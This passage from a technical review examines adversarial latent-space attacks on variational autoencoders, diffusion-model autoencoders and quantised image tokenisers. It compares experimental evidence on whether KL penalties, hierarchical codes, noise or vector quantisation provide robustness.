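Researchers designed the penalty to encourage disentanglement, in which each code dimension corresponds to one factor such as size or rotation. Disentanglement probably doesn't explain the penalty's effect on robustness, since Willetts and colleagues found no simple relation between a disentanglement score and resistance to attack. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) reports that training on dSprites lowered the total correlation without consistently improving disentanglement.

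### Attacks on the penalised models

Willetts and colleagues ran targeted latent attacks on beta-TCVAEs trained on three datasets of computer-generated images, dSprites (simple shapes), Chairs and 3D Faces. They tried 50 values of C, the weight on the length of the change, between 2⁻²⁰ and 2²⁰. They also varied the number of code dimensions from 4 to 128, which made little difference.

Willetts and colleagues mainly measured the loss that the attacker reached, where a higher loss means a less successful attack. On all three datasets, this loss was much higher for β above 1 than for an ordinary VAE. In many cases it fell again when β became too large, which they linked to the weaker pressure for good reconstructions.

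In one example, the attacker altered a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman to make it decode to an image of the editor Anna Wintour. With an ordinary VAE, the result looked substantially like Wintour. With a beta-TCVAE as the defence, the result did not look like Wintour, but it was not a good reconstruction of Jackman either.

Reconstructions of unattacked inputs also became worse. The ordinary ELBO, without the extra weight, fell as β rose, and at β = 20 the beta-TCVAE lost many finer facial features. Kuzina and colleagues trained models on MNIST that let us compare the two penalties. Their ordinary VAE had a squared reconstruction error of 579.

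| β | Error, beta-VAE | Error, beta-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 824 | 828 |
| 5 | 1,485 | 1,325 |
| 10 | 2,499 | 1,686 |

The total-correlation penalty is cheaper at high β, as Willetts and colleagues argued, but it has no advantage at β = 2.

A targeted attack could appear to fail only because the VAE reconstructs the target poorly even without an attack. Willetts and colleagues checked for this and found that, as β rose, the distance between the target and the attack's result grew faster than the distance between the target and its own reconstruction. They concluded that blurring did not explain the robustness. The check is hard to interpret because, in the main text, the first distance is measured from the attacked output, but in the caption of the plots it is measured from the attacked input.

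### Adding more layers of code

Willetts and colleagues moved to hierarchical VAEs to recover the lost quality. Adding the penalty to a simple chain, where each layer generates the next, did not help. They suspected that an attacker needs to manipulate only the bottom layer, because it is the only one the image depends on directly. Their Seatbelt-VAE feeds every layer to the decoder and penalises the total correlation of the top layer.

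In the attack on faces, the Seatbelt-VAE's output still looked like Jackman. With four layers, it resisted all three kinds of attack better than single-layer models did. One attack matched the target's posteriors by KL divergence, another by Wasserstein distance, and the third maximized the target's likelihood under the decoder. Its ELBO also fell more slowly as β rose.

They then trained classifiers on either the codes or the reconstructions, using convolutional networks for the reconstructions. They attacked the encoder, choosing targets with a different label. The table gives the percentage of correct labels without and then with the attack.

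| Data and input to the classifier | VAE | Beta-TCVAE | Seatbelt-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, codes | 72 → 15 | 69 → 46 | 78 → 57 |
| SVHN, reconstructions | 67 → 13 | 64 → 36 | 67 → 41 |
| CIFAR-10, codes | 57 → 16 | 49 → 26 | 48 → 39 |
| CIFAR-10, reconstructions | 44 → 7 | 42 → 32 | 41 → 34 |

These results are better evidence of a practical benefit than the attacker's loss, because they measure the harm to someone using the codes. Most of the gain over the ordinary VAE comes from the penalty, and the extra layers add less. However, the attacker did not use the classifier, and an attack aimed directly at it could do more damage.

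### Results that point the other way

Kuzina and colleagues tried such attacks and found much less protection. They trained convolutional VAEs with 64 code dimensions and used the same untargeted attacks and measures as in their tests of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). They measured how similar the reconstructions were before and after an attack on the encoder, and how accurate a linear classifier was under attack. For the beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE, they tried β values of 2, 5 and 10 and kept the most robust. The reconstruction errors they report for the chosen models all match those for β = 2.

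Each cell gives the result at radius 0.1 and then at 0.2.

| Data and measure | VAE | Beta-VAE | Beta-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, similarity | 0.70, 0.36 | 0.75, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.45 |
| FashionMNIST, similarity | 0.59, 0.47 | 0.52, 0.41 | 0.52, 0.42 |
| ColorMNIST, similarity | 0.36, 0.19 | 0.50, 0.38 | 0.35, 0.20 |
| MNIST, accuracy | 8%, 5% | 11%, 1% | 5%, 3% |
| FashionMNIST, accuracy | 0%, 1% | 0%, 0% | 1%, 2% |
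| ColorMNIST, digit accuracy | 4%, 2% | 8%, 5% | 8%, 5% |
| ColorMNIST, colour accuracy | 6%, 6% | 21%, 18% | 6%, 5% |

The table above follows the detailed results in the appendix, which give the beta-VAE's similarity on ColorMNIST as 0.50 at radius 0.1. The main text of the same work gives 0.75, but that figure and the one beside it are identical to the MNIST entries, so they are probably a copying error.

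The beta-VAE's reconstructions were more stable on two datasets and less stable on the third. The beta-TCVAE showed no consistent gain. Accuracy under attack stayed near zero almost everywhere. Standard errors were up to 6 percentage points, so only the beta-VAE's result for colour stands out. Correcting the codes of an ordinary VAE with HMC helped more than either penalty on all of these measures.

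### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a successful defence. The attack on Jackman's photograph produced a face that was neither Jackman nor Wintour. This counted as robust when robustness was measured by distance from the target, but it would count as damage under the measure Kuzina and colleagues used, which was the similarity between the reconstructions before and after the attack. A penalty can therefore make it harder to move a code to a chosen place without making it much harder to push the code away from its original position.

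The values of β are not comparable either. With a Gaussian decoder, the strength of the penalty depends on βv, and Willetts and colleagues fixed v at 0.1. The same β gives a different amount of overlap with a different decoder or scale of pixel values. The ranges tested also differ. Camuto and colleagues compared β = 0.1 with β = 10, whereas Kuzina and colleagues seem to have compared β = 1 with β = 2.

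The two sets of experiments agree where they are most alike. Both include untargeted attacks on MNIST, and in both the reconstructions of a beta-VAE were more stable than those of an ordinary VAE. On FashionMNIST, where the results come closest to conflicting, Camuto and colleagues reported a bound and a test with random noise, neither of which measures the worst change an attacker can find. Willetts and colleagues found the rise in the attacker's loss on datasets of rendered objects that vary smoothly in a few factors, which may suit the penalty better than clothing does.

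Attacks on a classifier are more damaging than attacks on the reconstruction. A code near a linear classifier's boundary needs to move only a short way to change the predicted class. A flatter decoder does not help, since the classifier takes the code directly as input. This may explain why a beta-VAE could have more stable reconstructions on MNIST and still lose nearly all its classification accuracy.

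### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work gives reason for caution about the older results. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attacked a beta-VAE and a VAE with a total-correlation penalty, both trained on CelebA, using one perturbation for all images. Their attack keeps the gradient from fading by combining the distortion of the output with distortions at every intermediate layer. It did up to 12.66% more damage to the total-correlation model than the strongest earlier attack, but about the same damage to the beta-VAE. When they added the HMC correction and designed the attacks to account for it, the new attack did up to 35% more damage to the total-correlation model than the best alternative, and up to 78% more to the beta-VAE. They did not vary β or test an ordinary VAE, so these figures do not show whether the penalty helps.

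*Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2025) compares a beta-VAE with two VAEs that learn from additional information about each image, such as known physical properties. The beta-VAE was the most vulnerable of the three to a simple one-step gradient attack. Training with information about what the code should represent may therefore protect a VAE better than a general KL penalty does.

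How much a large β worsens reconstruction depends on the data. *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection* (2026) raises β to widen the encoder's noise and smooth the decoder. The model's reconstruction error on normal test images rose only from 1.14 to 1.24 as β went from 1 to 30, a much smaller proportional increase than on MNIST. To limit the loss of quality, the method trains in three cycles, each raising β from 0 to a maximum of 30 or 50. The paper does not test attacks.

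A VAE can also be trained against attacks without changing β. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* fine-tunes a trained VAE on adversarial perturbations, with an added term that keeps its codes close to the original ones. The paper reports better image quality as well as greater robustness, so a loss of quality may be avoidable.

### How more overlap can mean less damage

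A heavier penalty can make posteriors more alike and still help, because what the attacker gains from moving a code depends on the decoder. Take two training inputs a distance D apart, with posterior means +m and −m and standard deviation s. The best decoder outputs a weighted average of them, and at code z its output lies

(D/2) tanh(mz/s²)

from their midpoint. With m = 2 and s = 0.1, moving the code from −0.05 to 0.05 switches the output from one input to the other. With m and s both 0.71, which is the best arrangement for inputs 2.5√v apart at β = 1, the same move changes the output by 7% of D. Wide posteriors force the decoder to change slowly, so an attack that moves the code only part of the way does less harm.

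Even a complete match does less harm. In the second case, the reconstructions from the two means are only 0.76D apart, so an attacker who turns one posterior into the other moves the reconstruction by just that much. But this protection comes from discarding information, so the decoder blurs the two inputs together even when no one attacks.

In a fully collapsed VAE, the attacker's loss is zero before any pixel has changed because every input has the same posterior, but the attack achieves nothing because the code carries no information about the input. Useful values of β are well below the point of full collapse. At these values, the decoder is less sensitive to changes in the code, but the code still separates the inputs that matter.

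### Why the attacker's loss is a poor measure

The divergence that the attacker minimises depends on β even without an attack. In the linear example, the divergence between the posteriors of (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) falls from 7.5 nats at β = 1 to 0.5 at β = 8. If an attacker changes x1 from 1 to 0, halfway to the target, the attack removes three quarters of the initial divergence at both values of β. The remaining divergence is 1.88 nats at β = 1 and 0.13 at β = 8, which makes the attack at β = 8 look far more successful.

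A rise in the loss can be equally misleading. KL divergence measures gaps relative to the posterior's noise, so it can grow greatly when posteriors narrow, even if their means don't move. In the deepest and most heavily penalised Seatbelt-VAEs, the attacker's loss was about ten million times higher than in the baseline, but the target's negative log-likelihood under the attacked code only doubled. The loss for these models also sums the divergences across all layers, so its scale differs from that of a single-layer VAE.

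The range of C is also a problem. At C = 2²⁰, almost any change to the image is penalized more than it helps the attack, so the attacker leaves the image nearly as it was. The loss is then close to the divergence between the posteriors of the two original images. Including such trials in the average can raise the loss for a model whose posteriors are further apart relative to their noise, even if that model is no harder to attack.

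A fair comparison between values of β would fix the size of the change to the input and measure three distances. The distance from the attacked reconstruction to the target shows whether the attacker got the chosen result. The distance from the attacked reconstruction to the original image shows how much damage the attack did. The distance from the ordinary reconstruction to the original image shows whether a model resists attack only because it reconstructs nothing well.

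## Autoencoders trained with little or no KL penalty

Engineers train the autoencoders in image generators with almost no KL penalty, so these autoencoders can be used to test what the KL term contributes. They should be far easier to attack than ordinary VAEs if the KL term is the main protection against latent-space attacks, and far harder to attack if it is the main reason that different inputs share a posterior.

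### Posteriors that are almost points

In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) split image generation into two stages. They first trained an autoencoder, then a diffusion model that generates new codes from random noise. Stable Diffusion uses this design.

The autoencoder of their text-to-image model shrinks each side of an image by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers at each remaining position. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers and its code only 16,384, or one for every 48. The posterior also has a variance for each code number, which brings its total to 32,768 numbers, so the image can change in at least 753,664 independent directions that leave the posterior unchanged to first order.

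Rombach and colleagues gave the KL term a weight of about 10⁻⁶. Their purpose was to stop the codes from spreading over an arbitrary scale. To see why so small a weight makes the posteriors almost points, suppose that noise of variance σ² in one code dimension adds ½cσ² to the reconstruction loss. The constant c measures how sharply the loss rises as the code moves. The part of the total loss that depends on σ is then

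½cσ² + (β/2)(σ² − log σ²),

which is smallest at σ² = β/(β + c). With c = 1, the best standard deviation is 0.71 at β = 1 and 0.001 at β = 10⁻⁶. The real widths depend on how the reconstruction loss is scaled, and Rombach and colleagues did not report them.

The table shows the linear example at the same two weights, with v = 0.25 and the decoder retrained for each. It compares the untouched inputs (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0).

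| Quantity | β = 1 | β = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior standard deviation, first dimension | 0.25 | 0.00025 |
| Divergence between the two posteriors (nats) | 7.5 | 8,000,000 |
| Shortest change that matches the means, no stray coefficient | 2 | 2 |
| Shortest change that matches the means, stray coefficient of 10 | 0.097 | 0.100 |

The divergence grows about a millionfold, but the attacker needs almost the same change to the input. Training does not change the stray coefficient at either KL weight, so in this example the KL term neither causes nor prevents the attack. A nonlinear decoder could behave differently, because posteriors this narrow allow the lookup table that Willetts and colleagues described.

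Narrow posteriors make a strict match harder. To come within 0.2 standard deviations of the target, the attacker would have to place the mean to within 0.00005, and rounding the pixels to 256 levels could easily shift it by more than that. But if the decoder's output changes slowly with the code, a near miss still produces nearly the same picture. Attacks on these models therefore often minimise the plain distance between codes and ignore the posterior widths.

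### Autoencoders of 2025 and 2026

Stable Diffusion's autoencoder is still a common baseline in research. *SlotDiT* (2026) compares it with VA-VAE, which shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 16 but keeps 32 numbers per position. VA-VAE also aligns its codes with the features of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels.

In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) dropped both the KL term and the VAE's encoder. They froze an existing encoder (DINOv2, SigLIP2 or MAE) and trained only a decoder. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the code has 256 positions with 768 numbers each, or 196,608 in total. The image contains the same number of values, so counting dimensions no longer proves that different inputs must share a code. The encoder may still discard information, but the reconstructions were closer to real images than Stable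 Diffusion's, with a Fréchet inception distance of 0.49 using DINOv2 and 0.16 using MAE, compared with 0.62.

A frozen encoder gives each training image one exact code, so the decoder learns only from isolated points. A diffusion model produces codes that slightly miss those points. Zheng and colleagues therefore added noise to the codes while training the decoder. The engineer chooses the amount of noise, which in a VAE is set by the balance between the KL and reconstruction terms. The noise can make the decoder smoother, but it has no effect on the encoder, which a latent-space attack exploits.

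Other recent designs lie between these two. *PixelDiT2* (2026) describes RPiAE, which adapts a pretrained encoder while keeping it close to a frozen copy, then compresses its features in a variational stage. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the encoder frozen and combines its last few layers, which recovers more fine detail. These designs are meant to produce better images, and a pretrained encoder is not robust by default. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of attacks on systems built on CLIP, an encoder that, like SigLIP2, learns from images paired with text.

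### Protecting photographs with a latent-space attack

The best-known attacks on Stable Diffusion's encoder are meant to protect people from having their online photographs edited into false scenes with an image generator. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj et al., 2023) presents PhotoGuard, which lets the owner of a photograph alter it slightly before publishing it, so that the generator edits it badly.

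PhotoGuard's encoder attack chooses a target code, such as that of a plain grey image, and solves

minimise over d: ‖E(x+d) − z_target‖², with no colour value changed by more than 16/255,

where E is the encoder. It takes 200 gradient steps. To the generator, the protected photograph then resembles the grey image.

Salman and colleagues made 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared the results for protected and unprotected photographs. Structural similarity between the two sets of results was 0.58 with the encoder attack and 0.75 with random noise of the same strength. The Fréchet inception distance was 130.6 with the attack and 82.6 with noise. The generator still followed the text prompt under the encoder attack, so a prompt for two men at a wedding produced two men in wedding suits, but with visible flaws. A second attack, which targeted the final picture and took gradients through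 several steps of the diffusion model, also removed the suits and raised the distance to 167.6, but it needed much more memory.

The limit of 16/255 is about 0.063 per colour value. In 2017, Kos and colleagues needed average changes of 0.051 on house numbers and 0.088 on faces to attack VAE-GANs. Stable Diffusion's larger images give an attacker more pixels to change, and the measures of success differ, so these numbers are not a fair basis for ranking the models. But they give no sign that nearly dropping the KL term makes targeted attacks impossible, or possible with only a tiny fraction of the usual change.

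### The encoder is the weak part

A protective perturbation could work by misleading the encoder, the diffusion model or both. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, examined PhotoGuard and two other methods, AdvDM and Mist, on anime, artworks, landscapes and portraits. They found three pieces of evidence against the encoder:

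- After normalising pixels and codes to a common scale, they found that the largest change in the code could be ten times the largest change in the image.
- Encoding and decoding a protected image, without running the diffusion model at all, already produced the same blur, coloured patterns or traces of the target as in the edited pictures.
- When they attacked the codes directly, with a limit almost ten times the one for pixels, the diffusion model's noise predictions usually remained reasonable.

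The last test separates the two networks best because it bypasses the encoder. Xue and colleagues suggested that the diffusion model resists attack because it receives random noise along with the code. They also used the finding to speed up protection. Skipping the gradient through the diffusion model cut the time per image from about 65 seconds to 30 and halved the memory.

None of this shows that the tiny KL weight made the encoder fragile. Encoders with an ordinary KL term also amplify small changes, and isolating the effect of the weight would require training the same autoencoder with several KL weights.

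### Pushing a posterior to a single point

Guo, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse*, did use the posterior's variance. Their attack needs only the encoder, which has 3.39% of the generator's parameters. It minimises the divergence from q(z|x+d) to a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v = 10⁻⁸, which is

½ Σ_j ((σ_j² + μ_j²)/v − 1 + log(v/σ_j²)).

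The attack pushes one image's posterior towards a point at the origin rather than towards the prior. Despite the name, the result therefore differs from posterior collapse in training.

Because v is so small, the means dominate this loss. A mean of 1 adds 50 million nats, while reducing a standard deviation from 0.001 to 0.0001 removes only about 47. The attack is therefore almost the same as PhotoGuard's with a target code of all zeros.

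Guo and colleagues compared five methods on 1,000 photographs with the same pixel limit of 16/255. They used a learned perceptual measure to compare edits of protected images with edits of unprotected ones. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and an empty prompt, the difference was 0.62 for their attack, 0.56 for PhotoGuard and 0.50 for AdvDM. Their attack produced the largest difference for all five prompts. By Fréchet inception distance, however, it disrupted the edits most for only one prompt and least for three. Their attack is strong, but whether it beats the others depends on how disruption is measured.

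Perturbations made with the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 also worked best of the five methods on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and XL. The scores for this test were rescaled to give the best method a 1 every time, so they do not show how much protection remained. Success on version 2.0 is unsurprising because its autoencoder is a fine-tuned copy of the earlier one.

### Does the protection last?

Salman and colleagues themselves warned that cropping, rotating or filtering a protected photograph before editing it might undo the protection. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) reports that saving a PhotoGuard image as a JPEG at a quality between 95% and 85% removes enough of the perturbation to allow stable edits. This suggests that the attack relies on fine patterns, which JPEG compression discards first. Natural images contain little of these patterns, so a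 stray encoder response to them, like the response to x3 in the linear example, would explain the result.

A protector can prepare for such processing. Guo and colleagues tested their attack against Adv-Clean, a filter for removing adversarial perturbations, and the attack remained the most disruptive of the five methods. They also tested it against a second defence, which is described in the text as a slight blur and in a figure caption as JPEG compression. There, the attack led on every measure only after they had adapted it to that defence.

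Photographs are harder to protect against commercial editors, because the protector usually has no access to the editors' weights. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested perturbations designed to transfer between models and found them ineffective against production editors. A strong latent-space attack on a known encoder therefore may not give owners lasting protection for their photographs.

### Codes without noise

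A deterministic autoencoder returns one code for each input and no variance, so neither total variation nor KL divergence can measure how close two different codes are. In practice, the relevant quantities are the distance between the codes and how fast the decoder's output changes over that distance.

There is little direct evidence on whether the noise in a VAE's code protects it. Tabacof and colleagues found in 2016 that VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found that the defence based on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo worked less well on the codes of the one deterministic model they included, a masked autoencoder (MAE), than on those of VAEs. But the MAE was trained on a different task, filling in hidden parts of an image, and also differed from the VAEs in architecture and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect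 of the noise.

The GRILL attack counters the fading gradients that can make a model look robust. Gradients fade in poorly conditioned layers, whose weight matrices have singular values near zero. Three layers that each shrink a component of the gradient by a factor of 100 leave a millionth of it.

GRILL multiplies the distortion of the output, δ*, by the sum of the distortions δ_k after each intermediate layer k. The gradient of this product is

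(Σ_k δ_k) ∇δ* + δ* Σ_k ∇δ_k.

If the gradient of the output distortion, ∇δ*, fades during backpropagation, the second part still guides the search through gradients from earlier layers. This part is multiplied by δ*, so it is stronger when the output is badly distorted.

The tests of GRILL applied a single perturbation to all 2,000 images in each setting. The table gives the increase in output distortion over the strongest earlier attack, where that increase was reported. DiffAE is an autoencoder that decodes with a diffusion model. The attacks on defended models took the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo correction into account.

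| Model | Poor conditioning | Gain without defence | Largest gain with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | Many layers | 38% to 57% | 102% |
| DiffAE | Last encoder layer | 14% to 16% | 15% |
| MAE | Mild | None on average | None |

The gains were largest where many layers had near-zero singular values, which supports the paper's explanation. Further tests on NVAE and DiffAE also fit it. The earlier attacks' gradients were concentrated near zero, while GRILL's were larger and more varied. Removing the factor δ* weakened GRILL, especially on NVAE.

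Earlier robustness figures for deep hierarchical VAEs such as NVAE are therefore the most doubtful. Figures for small VAEs without a defence are probably more accurate, because GRILL did about as well as older attacks on a beta-VAE. All of these attacks were untargeted, so the gains do not measure how much easier it becomes to match a chosen code.

### Codes from a fixed list

A vector-quantised VAE (VQ-VAE) gives neighbouring inputs exactly the same code. Its encoder produces a set of vectors, and a quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned list called the codebook. If the nearest entry is at distance d₁ and the second nearest at d₂, moving the vector by less than (d₂ − d₁)/2 cannot change which entry is chosen. A small change to the input therefore leaves the code unchanged, unless the encoder amplifies it enough to move a vector beyond this margin.

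The same rounding can help an attacker. In the linear example with β = 1, suppose a quantiser replaces the first mean with −0.5 or 0.5, whichever is nearer. The input (1, 1, 0) has a mean of 0.484 and gets 0.5, while (−1, 1, 0) gets −0.5. Without a stray coefficient, no change shorter than 1 affects the code of (1, 1, 0), but a change slightly longer than 1 can give it the code of (−1, 1, 0). Matching the mean without the quantiser takes a change of 2. With a stray coefficient of 10, the change needed is 0.048 with the quantiser and 0.097 without it. Sharing a code with close neighbours protects an input, but the encoder is at fault if a small change gives the input the code of a distant target.

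*Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic, 2026) compared a VAE with a VQ-VAE as filters for radio signals. Each signal passed through one of the autoencoders, and then a classifier tried to identify which of six modulation methods the signal used. The VQ-VAE reduced 2,048 numbers to 64 choices from a codebook of 128 entries, or 448 bits.

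Under a strong iterative attack with a limit of 0.1, the classifier's accuracy was about 33% without a filter and 54% with the VAE. With the VQ-VAE, it stayed above 95% for small to medium perturbations. Under a weaker one-step attack, accuracy with the VAE was 84%. The VQ-VAE also had a KL term that favoured a uniform choice among codebook entries, but its weight was only 0.01.

These attacks took their gradients from the classifier, and Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic describe no attack on the VQ-VAE through its quantiser, so their results show that the VQ-VAE removes perturbations designed for another network. An attacker who knows about the VQ-VAE could target its encoder instead. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic also built a quantiser into a classifier, which kept about 90% accuracy under the strong attack, but they do not explain how the attacker's gradient passed through the quantiser. Choosing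 the nearest codebook entry has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a poorly adapted attack can fail even if some perturbation would fool the classifier.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues adapted their attacks to the quantiser. One method moves the encoder's vectors before the quantiser acts on them, and another passes the gradient through the quantiser as if it were not there. They tested image tokenisers, which turn pictures into codebook entries for use by larger models. For a classifier built on the tokeniser UniTok, average accuracy over three datasets fell from 84.1% to 0.0% when the attack could change each colour value by at most 2/255.

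Targeted attacks worked too. With perturbations limited to 4/255, they moved a picture's vectors towards those of an unrelated target picture. A language model given the resulting codes then described the target, captioning a still life of fruit as a resting Samoyed dog and a train as a panda. The reconstructions also moved towards the target. Quantisation alone therefore does not prevent latent-space attacks.

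Attacks on another tokeniser, TiTok, changed about 125 of the 128 codebook choices on average, even when they failed to change the predicted class. The encoder evidently responded so strongly that almost no choice stayed within its margin. Bhagwatkar and colleagues then trained the encoders to keep the vectors of attacked images close to those of the originals, without changing the codebook or later networks, and the choices became stable under attack. The table gives UniTok's average accuracy after training against changes of different sizes.

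| Largest change in training | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original encoder) | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 82.4% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| 8/255 | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| 12/255 | 72.8% | 61.8% | 51.5% |
| 16/255 | 66.7% | 58.7% | 49.3% |

Training at 4/255 gave most of the protection against the smaller attack and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than two percentage points. At 16/255, accuracy was lower than at 12/255 both with and without an attack, probably because the encoder had begun to ignore differences that the classifier needs.
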